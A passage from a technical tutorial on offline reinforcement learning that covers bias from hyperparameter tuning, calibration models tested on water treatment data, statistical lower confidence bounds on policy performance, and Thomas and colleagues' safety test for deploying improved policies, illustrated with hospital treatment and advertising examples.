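$$\mathbb E\big[\hat\rho(\hat\pi)\big]\;\ge\;\rho(\pi^*)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\rho(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the highest score is at least as high as π*'s own score, which averages ρ(π*). The right-hand inequality holds because no candidate performs better than π*. On average, therefore, the winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's true performance, which is at least as high as the winner's true performance.

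Scoring the winner again on new records removes this bias, which is one reason to keep separate data for the final test. In the hospital example, the winner's second score would average 0.60.

### When tuning does harm

A policy that departs from the doctors' practice has a noisier score than one that stays close to it, so it is more likely to rank first by luck.

For example, suppose one candidate resembles the doctors' policy, performs at 0.62 and has a score that is almost exactly right. Ten others differ from the doctors' policy, perform at 0.55 and have scores with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each of the ten has a 32% chance of scoring above 0.62. If their errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one does, and the hospital then chooses a worse policy.

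Saito and Nomura found a similar effect in simulations of a single decision with ten possible actions. They tried 1,000 settings, using 1,000 records for training and another 1,000 for scoring. The search program, TPE, proposed settings similar to those that had already scored well. The search started from the behaviour policy and switched to another policy only if that policy scored higher. They repeated the experiment 25 times with each of three behaviour policies.

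When the behaviour policy chose actions at random, tuning found a much better policy. When the behaviour policy was moderately good, the scores rose a great deal during the search, but true performance hardly changed. When it was nearly optimal, the scores improved substantially, but the final policy was significantly worse than the starting one, and an operator with only the historical data could not have detected the decline.

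Searching more efficiently did not help. TPE found settings with higher estimated scores than random search, but it also tried more settings whose performance the estimator greatly overstated. When the behaviour policy was nearly optimal, random search found policies that actually performed better than TPE's.

Saito and Nomura propose two changes. They rank policies by a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate, which penalises noisy scores. They also mix each new policy with the behaviour policy, and increase the behaviour policy's share if it scores significantly better than most of the settings tried so far. With the nearly optimal behaviour policy, these changes prevented the large loss. Mixing improved the final result by 23.6%, while using the lower bound improved it by only 1.6%. The changes slowed the search when the behaviour policy was poor.

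These simulations involve only one decision, and longer trajectories would make the scores noisier. The harm appeared only when there was little room for improvement, which may be true of some hospitals, perhaps including the one in Michigan, where most patients already survive.

### Programs that keep learning after deployment

When a program will keep learning on the real system, the operator wants settings that let it collect as much reward as possible while it learns. Wang and colleagues compare settings in a *calibration model*, a simulator fitted to the historical data:

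1. Fit the model to the data.
2. For each combination of hyperparameters, start a new copy of the learning program in the model, let it learn for a fixed number of steps and record its average return. Repeat this several times and average the results.
3. Deploy the program with the best combination and let it learn on the real system.

The model only has to rank the hyperparameter settings correctly, so it doesn't have to be accurate enough to train a good policy. But it has to stay realistic for thousands of steps. A neural network that predicts each state from the previous one often fails at this because its errors accumulate.

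Wang and colleagues therefore build their simulations from real records. Given the current state and action, the model finds the three most similar records, picks one at random, with closer ones more likely to be chosen, and moves to the state that followed it. Every state in the simulation therefore actually occurred. If no similar record contains the chosen action, the model ends the run with the lowest return in the data, which discourages the program from exploring where there is no data.

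The results depend on how the model measures similarity. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall are close in a straight line but may be far apart for a robot that has to go around it. Wang and colleagues train a network to place states close together if one soon follows the other in the data.

On two small simulated tasks, with 30 datasets of 5,000 steps each, the model chose the same settings as a search on the task itself would have. Models based on neural networks often chose poor settings. Fixed policies trained on the same data generally did worse than a program that kept learning with randomly chosen settings. The data therefore seem to have been enough to choose settings but not to learn a good policy. However, a nearly optimal policy had produced the data, so they contained many successes.

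The theoretical guarantee is weak. Let T be the number of steps, r_max the largest reward, ε_r the largest error in the model's rewards, and ε_p the largest total error in its probabilities for the next state. If the operator repeats the simulations often enough to ignore random variation, the chosen settings earn less than the best ones by at most

$$2\varepsilon_r T+\varepsilon_p\,r_{\max}T^2$$

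With 1,000 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, no error in the rewards and an ε_p of only 0.001, the bound is 1,000. This is the most the program could earn in total, so the bound provides no useful information. Wang and colleagues suggest that a rough model may still be enough if good settings perform much better than bad ones, but they have not proved this.

An operator can simulate only the early part of learning, so Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best for hyperparameters whose influence fades as learning continues, such as the starting value of a learning rate that adjusts itself.

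### A test with water treatment data

Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, applied calibration models to data from a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, to choose the learning rate for a program that made predictions but controlled nothing. The program learned to predict a discounted sum of the future readings of three sensors, which measured the pressure at a filter membrane and the temperature and cloudiness of the incoming water.

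The plant has 480 sensor channels that record once a second. For the main experiment, Coblin and colleagues took about 350,000 records from one week and kept 142 measurements. They built two calibration models based on similar records, one using ordinary distance between measurements and the other using the learned measure of similarity. For comparison, they trained two neural networks to predict the next set of readings. They made five versions of each similarity-based model, leaving out a different block of data each time, and judged each learning rate by its worst rank across the five.

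To find out which learning rates were best, the researchers replayed later recordings to the program in their original order. They call this the "Online" setting, although the program never ran at the plant. Replay is a good substitute for a live run here because the program's predictions could not affect the water, but it would not work for a program that adjusted pumps or chemicals.

The models based on similar records produced realistic pressure readings over 30,000 steps but simulated the other two sensors less accurately. The neural networks tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps. Both models based on similar records generally ranked the learning rates correctly, but the neural networks did not. Ordinary distance worked better than the learned measure for temperature and cloudiness, perhaps because the researchers had tuned the learned measure for pressure.

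They next built a model from every tenth record in a year of data, about 3.2 million records. Building it took about ten hours on an ordinary four-core processor. Its simulations were closer to the real temperature readings than the one-week model's, but further from the real cloudiness readings. There was no clear difference for pressure.

Finally, they tested whether a calibration model could prepare the program for changing conditions. They trained the program on six months of data and used the next six to build a model for choosing the learning rate for further training. They then replayed pressure data that began one week, one month and three months later. A very low learning rate worked well for the earliest period but worse for the later ones, when the program had more to relearn. The model ranked rates between about 0.00001 and 0.0001 highest and did not reproduce the differences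 between periods. Starting the simulations from states similar to those in the test period, which an operator would not know in advance, hardly helped.

The study's results are encouraging for choosing one hyperparameter for a prediction task when conditions stay similar. Controlling the plant would be a harder test because the model would have to predict the effects of different actions, and the data may contain few examples of those actions.

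### A correct ranking is not enough

Suppose a hospital trains three policies with true survival rates of 0.910, 0.920 and 0.930, and ranks them correctly. The doctors' policy has a survival rate of 0.938, so deploying the best of the three would lead to about eight more deaths per 1,000 patients. A score that overstated each trained policy's survival rate by 0.05 would produce the same ranking, but it would make the best one look better than the doctors' policy.

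The guarantees for tournaments and calibration models do not rule out this possibility, because they compare the chosen candidate only with the best one. Even a calibration model that ranks settings correctly does not show how much harm the program might do while it learns on the real system. For a finished policy, the hospital needs to estimate the winner's performance, compare it with the baseline, and know how much too high the estimate could be.

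## Lower confidence bounds on performance

If a hospital estimates a candidate policy's performance at 0.60, it still needs to know how much lower the true figure could be. A lower confidence bound is a number L, computed from the historical data D, that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_c)\ge L(D)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

With δ = 0.05, this is a 95% bound. If the hospital collected many sets of records and computed L from each, L would exceed the policy's true performance in at most 5% of them.

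### What a 95% bound means

The 95% in a 95% lower bound describes how often the method gives a correct bound. Suppose an analyst computes a bound of 0.8 from a hospital's records. Thomas warns against telling the hospital's director that the policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 95%. The policy has one true performance, and the bound is also a fixed number once the records are collected, so the claim that the policy performs at 0.8 or better is either true or false. With an unusual set of records, some methods can produce a lower bound above 1, which is certainly wrong, even though they may be right 95% of the time.

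A low bound may reflect only a shortage of data rather than a bad policy. The bound also concerns the average return, so it does not measure how badly an individual patient might fare. In the 5% of cases where the bound is too high, nothing limits how far the true performance lies below it.

The lower end of a confidence interval is a better guide to whether a new policy is safe to deploy than the interval's width and centre. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, suggests that deployment looks safe when the interval is narrow and its centre is above the behaviour policy's performance. If the behaviour policy performs at 0.40, an interval from 0.39 to 0.47 meets both conditions but does not rule out that the new policy is worse.

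### Why large weights cause trouble

Importance sampling estimates the candidate's performance by averaging one weighted return per trajectory. Most weighted returns are small, and a few large ones make up much of the average. In the one-decision example, patients who recovered on treatment B are 17.5% of the records but contribute 0.525 of the 0.60 average. With ten treatments per patient, the 0.35% of patients who received B at least seven times contribute about 80% of the average.

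A bound has to allow for large values that the records may have missed. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool, does so using only the largest possible value b:

$$\mu\ \ge\ \bar X-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here μ is the true mean, X̄ is the average of the n weighted returns, and ln is the natural logarithm. This works well when b is 1. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, show what happens when it is not. They evaluated a policy for a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth. In 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps, the weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. They computed four 95% lower bounds from the same data:

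| Method | What it uses | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Average and largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | Also the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | All the values, in order of size | 0.055 |
| Truncated inequality | Average and variance after capping large values | 0.154 |

The top two bounds are useless because performance cannot be negative. Maurer and Pontil's bound is tighter than Hoeffding's because its term in b shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Anderson's bound depends on the largest value observed, not the largest possible, but it requires all trajectories to come from a single behaviour policy.

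### The truncated inequality

The truncated inequality is the method that Thomas and colleagues introduced. It replaces every weighted return X_i above a chosen level c with c itself, so that Y_i = min(X_i, c). With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mu\ \ge\ \bar Y-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2\,s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where Ȳ and s_Y² are the sample mean and variance of the truncated values.

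The proof divides each Y_i by c, which puts it between 0 and 1, applies Maurer and Pontil's inequality, and multiplies by c again. This gives a lower bound on the mean of the truncated values. Truncation can only lower a value, so the true mean is at least as high as the truncated mean, and the bound holds for it too. To get an upper bound from the same inequality, Thomas suggests replacing each return R with 1 − R, which is still nonnegative, before weighting. One minus the lower bound on the mean of these weighted values is then an upper bound on performance.

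The lower bound also remains valid if the candidate sometimes takes actions that the behaviour policy never took. The estimate then omits some returns, but this only makes the bound more cautious because returns are never negative. This is why returns have to be scaled to start at 0. Rawat notes that an operator whose rewards can be negative must shift them using a known lowest return before truncating.

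The choice of c involves a compromise. If c is small, truncation removes much of the mean, and if c is large, the middle term of the formula grows. The one-decision example shows both effects. Suppose the records contain each combination of treatment and result in exactly the expected proportions, so the average weighted return is 0.60 and the variance is 1.24:

| Truncation level c | Mean after truncation | Bound, 200 records | Bound, 1,000 records |
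|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

No weighted return exceeds 3 in this example, so c = 3 removes nothing and a higher c only increases the penalty. The current policy's performance is 0.40. Even with c = 3, the candidate's lower bound doesn't pass 0.40 until about 450 records, so 200 records are too few to show that the candidate is better, but 1,000 are enough.

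The analyst must choose c without looking at the trajectories used to compute the bound, because otherwise they could pick whichever value happened to make the bound high. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the trajectories to choose the c that they predict will give the highest bound on the rest, then compute the bound from the rest. In his dissertation, Thomas uses a fifth to choose c. He contrasts this approach with an earlier method by Bottou and colleagues, which sets c to the fifth-largest weight in the same data used to compute the bound and counts any trajectory with a weight at least that large as zero. The 95% guarantee of that method is only approximate because c depends on the data.

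The truncated inequality assumes that the trajectories are independent and the weights are correct. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and it allows data from several behaviour policies. But the bound is loose when there are few relevant records. In the ten-treatment example with 10,000 patients, the best choice of c gives a bound of about 0.16, although the candidate's true performance is 0.60.

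### Student's t

The truncated inequality has to hold for any distribution, however awkward. Student's t gives a higher bound by assuming that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution:

$$L=\bar X-\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the weighted returns, and t comes from a standard table and is about 1.65 for a 95% bound with 200 records. In the one-decision example, the bound is 0.47 with 200 records and 0.54 with 1,000. Both exceed the present policy's 0.40, and about 86 records would be enough for the bound to reach 0.40.

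The central limit theorem partly supports the assumption, because the average of many independent values becomes close to normal as their number grows. Textbooks often suggest that 30 values are enough. Weighted returns may need far more, because their average is not close to normal until the records include a fair number of the rare large values.

Student's t tends to be cautious when the upper tail is long. The bound is usually too high only when the average is too high, which happens when the records contain more large values than they should. But those values also increase s, which lowers the bound. The error rate can still exceed δ, as Thomas and colleagues point out in their paper on policy improvement.

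### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* uses the records themselves to estimate how much the average would vary from one dataset to another:

1. Draw n weighted returns at random from the n in the data, putting each one back after drawing it, and take their average.
2. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the averages from lowest to highest.
3. For a 95% bound, take roughly the 100th-lowest average.

Thomas and colleagues use a refinement called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), which adjusts the position in step 3. It computes

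$$z=z_0+\frac{z_0+z_\delta}{1-a\,(z_0+z_\delta)}$$

and takes the average at the position that corresponds to Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number z_δ is −1.645 for a 95% bound. The correction z₀ depends on how many of the 2,000 averages fall below the original one, and a measures how lopsided the distribution is. With z₀ = 0 and a = 0, Φ(z) is 5%, which is the 100th average. With a = 0.05, for a distribution with a long upper tail, it is 6.4%, or about the 129th, so the bound is slightly higher.

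In the one-decision example, BCa gives roughly 0.48 with 200 records and 0.54 with 1,000, almost the same as Student's t.

BCa assumes that averages vary among resamples as they would among real datasets. This holds only if the records resemble the population, including its rare large values. If a weighted return of 59,049 is missing from the data, it will be missing from every resample too.

The bootstrap also works with weighted importance sampling, which the truncated inequality does not allow because the weighted estimate is biased and does not break down into one value per trajectory. In Thomas's simulations, BCa with a weighted per-decision estimate usually gave the highest bounds of the methods he tried. With few trajectories, however, this estimate stays close to the behaviour policy's performance, so when the candidate was worse than the behaviour policy, the bound was too high much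 more than 5% of the time. Even then, the bound seldom exceeded the behaviour policy's performance, so an operator relying on it would rarely have replaced a better policy with a worse one.

### Error rates in simulation

Thomas and colleagues (2015) tested how often each 95% lower bound is too high. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with a true mean of 100 (shape 2, scale 50), computed the bound from each sample, and counted how many bounds exceeded 100. They ran 100,000 trials. In his dissertation, Thomas ran a million trials, with samples as small as five values.

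| Method | Share of bounds that were too high |
|---|---|
| Truncated inequality | 0% in every trial |
| Student's t | Below 5% for small samples, rising towards 5% |
| Bootstrap (BCa) | Close to 5%, but above it according to the dissertation |

The conference paper describes the bootstrap's error rate as about the correct 5% at every sample size, while the dissertation describes it as above 5%, though close for most sample sizes. The difference matters to an operator who has promised an error rate of at most 5%. The truncated inequality produced no errors, although a 5% error rate was acceptable, so it is more cautious than it needs to be and will reject some good policies.

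Thomas and colleagues chose the gamma distribution because its long upper tail resembles that of importance-weighted returns, but the resemblance is weak for long trajectories. The gamma distribution's standard deviation is 0.7 times its mean, while the ratio for the weighted returns is 1.9 in the one-decision example and about 80 in the ten-treatment example. The simulation is therefore good evidence for how Student's t and the bootstrap behave with mildly uneven weights, but it provides little evidence for very uneven ones.

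### The advertising test

Thomas also tested the truncated inequality on a problem closer to a real deployment decision. A program chooses which of two groups of advertisements to show a visitor over ten visits to a large company's website. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. He used a simulator that Adobe had built from the company's data, so he could also measure the new policy's performance by running it.

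The historical data were 100,000 simulated trajectories, 90% from the policy in use and 10% from one that chose between the two groups at random. The results, in clicks per visit, were:

| Quantity | Clicks per visit |
|---|---|
| Observed rate of the old policy | 0.00432 |
| 95% lower bound for the new policy | 0.00447 |
| Weighted importance sampling estimate for the new policy | 0.00484 |
| "True" rate of the new policy, from 2 million simulated trajectories | 0.004957 |

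The bound is above the old policy's rate, so the data support the change at 95% confidence. However, the bound establishes an improvement of only about 3.5%, whereas the new policy is about 15% better in the simulator. The comparison also treats the old policy's observed rate as exact, even though that rate is estimated from a limited number of clicks.

Thomas then solved the inequality for δ instead of for the bound, which gives the confidence that the new policy reaches any chosen click rate. A manager can use this to see how likely a slight loss or a gain is. The confidence levels hold individually, not simultaneously.

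Thomas and colleagues needed much more data in an earlier advertising test, which used a simulator for another company with 20 visits per trajectory. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. It took 2 million trajectories for the 95% lower bound to reach 0.077, just above the old policy's average, and with 5 million it reached 0.0803. The later test probably needed fewer trajectories because they were half as long and Thomas used a form of per-decision weighting, which reduces variance.

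### Newer bounds

Much of the recent work tries to keep a strict guarantee without the truncated inequality's caution or its need for a well-chosen c. One approach, logarithmic smoothing, which Sakhi and colleagues proposed in 2024, shrinks large values gradually instead of cutting them off:

$$L=\frac{1}{\beta n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(1+\beta X_i)-\ln\frac1\delta\right]$$

With 200 records in the one-decision example, β = 0.2 gives a bound of 0.41, which is a large improvement on 0.26 and just above the present policy's performance. But β is another hyperparameter, and the bound falls to 0.29 with β = 1 and to −0.91 with β = 0.01. As with c, the analyst has to choose β before seeing the records or by using separate data.

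Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, remove this choice by treating the problem as a series of bets. Suppose someone claims that the true mean is ν. A gambler who thinks it is higher starts with one unit of money and stakes a share b of it on each record in turn. After n records the gambler has

$$W_n(\nu)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-b+b\,\frac{X_i}{\nu}\right)$$

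If the mean is ν, every bet is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. Reaching that amount is therefore strong evidence that ν is too low. The 95% lower bound is the smallest ν at which the gambler has no more than 20 times the starting amount.

The best share b depends on the data. Ryu and colleagues therefore use the share that would have worked best in hindsight, and raise the threshold from 1/δ to √(π(n+1))/δ to pay for this (π here is the number 3.14…). For 200 records, that means about 503 units instead of 20. In the one-decision example, the resulting bound is 0.36 with 200 records and 0.48 with 1,000:

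| Method | Setting to choose | 200 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated inequality | c (here 3) | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Betting | None | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Student's t | None | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Bootstrap (BCa) | None | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Betting improves the lower bound most with the smaller dataset, although the resulting 0.36 is still below the present policy's 0.40. At 1,000 records it only matches the truncated inequality, but here the truncated inequality has the advantage of an ideal c, chosen without using any of the data.

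The betting bound requires non-negative values that each have the same expected value regardless of the earlier values, but it needs no upper limit on the weights. Ryu and colleagues also prove how close the bound comes to the true mean, assuming the values are independent and identically distributed. They tested the bound by using it to choose among 48 policies for single decisions, with three datasets and three sample sizes. In every case, picking the policy with the highest betting bound was the best of three selection methods or statistically indistinguishable from the best. They did not test long trajectories. The method could also use weighted returns from long trajectories, but the gap between the bound and the true mean still grows with the variance of those returns.

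The betting bound also holds at every sample size at once. A hospital that recomputes an ordinary 95% bound every month, and acts the first time it is high enough, has more than one chance to be wrong, so its overall error rate can exceed 5%. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) applies bounds designed for such repeated checks, called *confidence sequences*, to truncated doubly robust estimates. At any one sample size, these bounds are usually lower than those from a method designed for a single check.

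*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) bounds the whole distribution of returns for single decisions instead of only the average. That would let a hospital limit the share of patients who do very badly. Like those of the earlier methods, its bounds depend on either the largest weight or the average squared weight, and the ones that use the average squared weight are usually tighter.

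For long trajectories, avoiding full importance weights may bring the larger gains. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the bootstrap with an estimated model for problems with few enough situations to list, and describes earlier work that combined the bootstrap with fitted Q evaluation. *PERRY* computes intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic trajectories. Bounds that rely on a model, like the estimates behind them, may be too high if the recorded situations leave out something that affects the outcome.

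## The safety test

A hospital that can compute lower bounds still has to settle which policy to bound and which records to use for it. Thomas and colleagues put the whole procedure into one algorithm:

1. Put one fifth of the recorded trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a single candidate policy.
3. Compute the candidate's 1 − δ lower confidence bound from the test set.
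4. If the bound reaches the baseline ρ₋, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the hospital in the one-decision example has 1,000 records. It searches with 200 and finds the policy that gives treatment B to 75% of patients. If the other 800 contain each result in the expected proportion, the truncated inequality gives a lower bound of 0.46. This is above the doctors' 0.40, so the algorithm returns the policy. The bound would be 0.41 with 500 test records and 0.26 with 200, so the policy would fail the test with 200. Most of the data therefore goes to the test, although a larger training set might produce a better candidate.

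### Why bad hyperparameters cannot raise the error rate

The algorithm makes an error when it returns a policy that performs worse than the baseline. To see how often this can happen, we can consider any training set and the candidate π_c chosen using it. The test set is a separate sample that did not influence that choice.

If π_c meets the baseline, returning it is not an error. If π_c falls short, the algorithm returns it only when the bound L is at least ρ₋. Since ρ₋ is higher than the candidate's true performance, L must then be higher too, and a valid bound exceeds the true performance with probability at most δ:

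$$\Pr(\text{error}\mid D_{\text{train}})\;\le\;\Pr\big(L(D_{\text{test}})>\rho(\pi_c)\mid D_{\text{train}}\big)\;\le\;\delta$$

This holds for every training set, so it also holds on average over all the training sets the hospital might have drawn.

Hyperparameters affect only which candidate reaches the test. If training produces a candidate below the baseline with probability q, the error rate is at most qδ. Bad hyperparameters can raise q to 1, but the error rate still cannot exceed δ.

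However, the hospital finds fewer improvements with bad hyperparameters. Suppose that good settings produce a policy better than current practice half the time, and that the test passes 80% of such policies. The hospital then gets a better policy 40% of the time and a worse one at most 2.5% of the time. If bad settings produce a better policy only 5% of the time, the hospital gets a better policy 4% of the time and a worse one at most 4.75% of the time. The error rate is still below 5%, but more than half of the policies that pass could be worse than current practice, so tuning still affects how far the hospital can trust a policy that has passed.

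The proof fails if the test set influences the candidate policy. If a team sees its policy fail, changes the learning rate and tests the new policy on the same records, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Searching for a candidate that can pass

Any learning algorithm can supply the candidate, including one that needs careful tuning. But the policy with the highest estimated performance may be very hard to evaluate, so Thomas and colleagues designed a search that takes the coming test into account. For each policy π it considers, the search predicts from the training set what the lower bound would be with as many trajectories as the test set contains. It then gives the policy the score

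$$f(\pi)=\begin{cases}g(\pi) & \text{if the predicted bound is at least }\rho_-\\ \text{the predicted bound} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where g is the weighted importance sampling estimate of performance. With a baseline of 0.40, a policy with an estimate of 0.70 and a predicted bound of 0.35 scores 0.35. One with an estimate of 0.60 and a predicted bound of 0.46 scores 0.60, so the search prefers it.

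With few training trajectories, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on those trajectories by luck and then fails the test. This does not endanger anyone, but it wastes the test. A second version of the search therefore considers only mixtures of a new policy π and the initial policy π₀:

$$\mu_\alpha(a\mid s)=\alpha\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a\mid s)$$

If α is 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time.

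The mixture is also easier to evaluate than the candidate. In the example with ten treatments per patient, the candidate gives B 75% of the time and the doctors give it 25% of the time, so an equal mixture gives it 50% of the time. The largest possible weight falls from 59,049 to 1,024. By the earlier rule of thumb, 10,000 records provide about as much information as 560 patients treated under the mixture, compared with two under the candidate. The mixture performs at 0.50 instead of 0.60, so the hospital loses half of the improvement but has a much better chance of demonstrating the other half.

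The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation within the training set. Thomas and colleagues describe the whole procedure as free of hyperparameters that require expert tuning. Someone still has to choose the form of the policies the search considers, and a poor choice may mean no candidate ever passes.

### Why the test set allows only one test

If a hospital tests several promising policies and deploys one that passes, its chance of deploying a bad policy can exceed 5%. If two policies are both worse than the baseline, each has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. With 20 bad policies and independent tests, it can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

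Tests on the same records are usually not independent, so the true figure might be lower or higher. A limit that holds in every case is the *union bound*. Let E_i be the event that bad policy i passes. Then

$$\Pr(E_1\text{ or }E_2\text{ or}\dots\text{or }E_k)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Pr(E_i)\;\le\;k\delta$$

The first inequality holds because the sum counts any overlap between the events more than once. For 20 tests at 5%, the limit is 100%, so the hospital would have no guarantee.

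The hospital can restore the guarantee by testing each of the k policies at δ/k, since the errors then add up to at most δ. This is the *Bonferroni correction*, and it lowers every bound. The table shows its effect on the good candidate in the one-decision example, with 1,000 test records and the truncated inequality:

| Policies tested | Error rate allowed for each | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.48 |
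| 5 | 1% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.398 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.36 |

The doctors' performance is 0.40, so the candidate passes if it is one of 20 policies tested but narrowly fails if it is one of 100. Each further policy loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on k only through its logarithm. Testing a handful of policies may therefore be better than testing one if the hospital has little confidence in its ranking of them.

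*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for single decisions between two treatments. The algorithm first finds policies that look nearly optimal on the training data. Where these policies disagree about a patient, the final policy can abstain and let the baseline policy choose the treatment. Abstaining earns a small bonus during training, and a larger bonus leads to more abstention and fewer departures from the baseline. The algorithm trains one candidate for each of several bonuses, tests them in turn at δ/k, starting with the smallest bonus, and returns the first that passes.

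Sawarni and colleagues also directly bound the difference in performance between the candidate and baseline policies. This accounts for uncertainty in the baseline's performance, and it can reduce variance because the two policies treat many patients the same way. In the one-decision example, the variance per patient is 0.76 for the difference and 1.24 for the candidate's performance alone.

They compared their algorithm with two versions of the 2015 algorithm on simulated data, using five bonuses and δ = 0.05. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, their algorithm's error rate was at most 5%. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than the other methods, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer, testing only the policy with the highest estimate worked better. Their bound assumes that the average is normally distributed, so the 5% is not an exact guarantee. The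 simulations do not cover sequences of decisions.

Another solution is to keep a third set of records for choosing among policies. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* applies this to offers on two banks' websites. The program produced a new policy in each round of training and kept the one with the highest lower bound on a validation set. It then computed a final bound using data from visitors who appeared in neither of the other sets. The final bound avoids the overestimate that comes from picking the highest of many scores.

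### Results in simulation

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small grid, an advertising problem, and Mountain Car, the standard underpowered-car problem from the earlier comparison of bounds. They set the baseline to the initial policy's estimated performance and δ to 0.05.

On Mountain Car, the algorithm with the truncated inequality never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories. It could guarantee an improvement with 900, or with 400 when it also used mixed policies and cross-validation. Student's t needed less data than the truncated inequality, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods led to an optimal policy.

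Only the truncated inequality makes the algorithm safe in the strict sense. Thomas and colleagues call the versions with Student's t and the bootstrap *semi-safe*, because their safety depends on a false but reasonable assumption. They defend this by pointing out that the strictly safe version also assumes that the process does not change over time, which is rarely quite true. When it does change, the error from treating an average as normally distributed may be minor in comparison.

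An incremental version of the algorithm deploys each policy that passes the test and uses it to collect more data. With the bootstrap, it could find improvements after as few as 50 trajectories. After 200 trajectories on Mountain Car, the incremental version with Student's t or the bootstrap reached an average return of 0.70 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 when the algorithm ran once on 200 trajectories from the initial policy. Each better policy produces more data about good behaviour, which makes the next improvement easier to demonstrate.

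In these incremental runs, the algorithm never wrongly approved a policy on the grid or in the advertising problem. On Mountain Car, it did so less than 0.6% of the time. These rates are reassuring but do not show that the test itself catches nearly all bad policies. The algorithm makes an error only if a bad candidate reaches the test, and the search may have produced few bad candidates. The advertising problem also had only ten runs of each version, and ten runs without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 26%.

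The advertising problem used a simulator based on real data, as the earlier advertising tests did. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, the algorithm received 31 numbers describing each visitor and made up to 20 choices per visitor. Random choices led to a click about 0.38% of the time.

At that rate, 50 visitors produce about four clicks, of which about three fall in the test set. The bootstrap assumes that the records resemble the population, which is hard to believe with only three clicks. An operator should therefore not assume that 50 trajectories are enough when rewards are rare. The earlier advertising test with the truncated inequality needed 2 million trajectories to show that a given policy was slightly better than the old one. It probably needed far more than 50 because its bound was more cautious and because the policy had not come from a search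 for one that would pass.

### Deploying one policy after another

A website or a hospital will usually keep collecting data after it adopts a new policy and may want to improve on it later. The incremental version, called Daedalus, works as follows:

1. Start a list of approved policies that contains only the initial policy.
2. Run the policy on the list with the highest estimated performance for a fixed number of trajectories. Add one fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set.
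3. Search for a candidate and run the safety test.
4. If the candidate passes and its estimate is higher than that of every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.
5. Return to step 2.

Daedalus empties the test set because its trajectories were used to help decide which policy would run next. That policy produces new training data, which affect the next candidate. Keeping the old trajectories would mean testing that candidate on data that had influenced its selection.

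However, emptying the test set throws away most of the data after each success. Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the test set. They expect the old trajectories to have little influence on later candidates, while a growing test set gives much tighter bounds. All their incremental results come from this variant. With the truncated inequality, Daedalus2 is strictly safe only until the first policy change, after which its guarantee is approximate.

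Even with fresh test data, the guarantee applies to each round separately. By the union bound, the probability of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most min{1, kδ}. The 2015 paper gives min{1, 2δ} for any number of rounds, which is correct for two rounds but not in general. Suppose δ is 5%, and each of three rounds tests a bad policy on new data and passes it with probability δ. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, which is more than 2δ, or 10%. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, which Thomas and Theocharous wrote with other colleagues, repeats the passage with min{1, kδ}, so the 2 is probably a misprint.

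If a hospital tests a new policy every year, with a 5% limit on the chance of passing a bad one, its chance of passing at least one bad policy in ten years is at most 50%. That chance could be 40% if every candidate were bad and the tests were independent. To keep it within 5%, a hospital that plans ten tests can run each at 0.5%. A hospital that does not know how many tests it will run can allow δ/(i(i+1)) for test number i. With δ = 0.05, this gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many tests it runs.

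The union bound limits the chance of ever approving a policy that performs below a fixed baseline. If the baseline stays at the initial policy's performance, a later policy could be worse than the one it replaces and still count as safe. The operator can prevent this by raising the baseline after each success, but that makes the test harder for later candidates to pass.

### Testing during training

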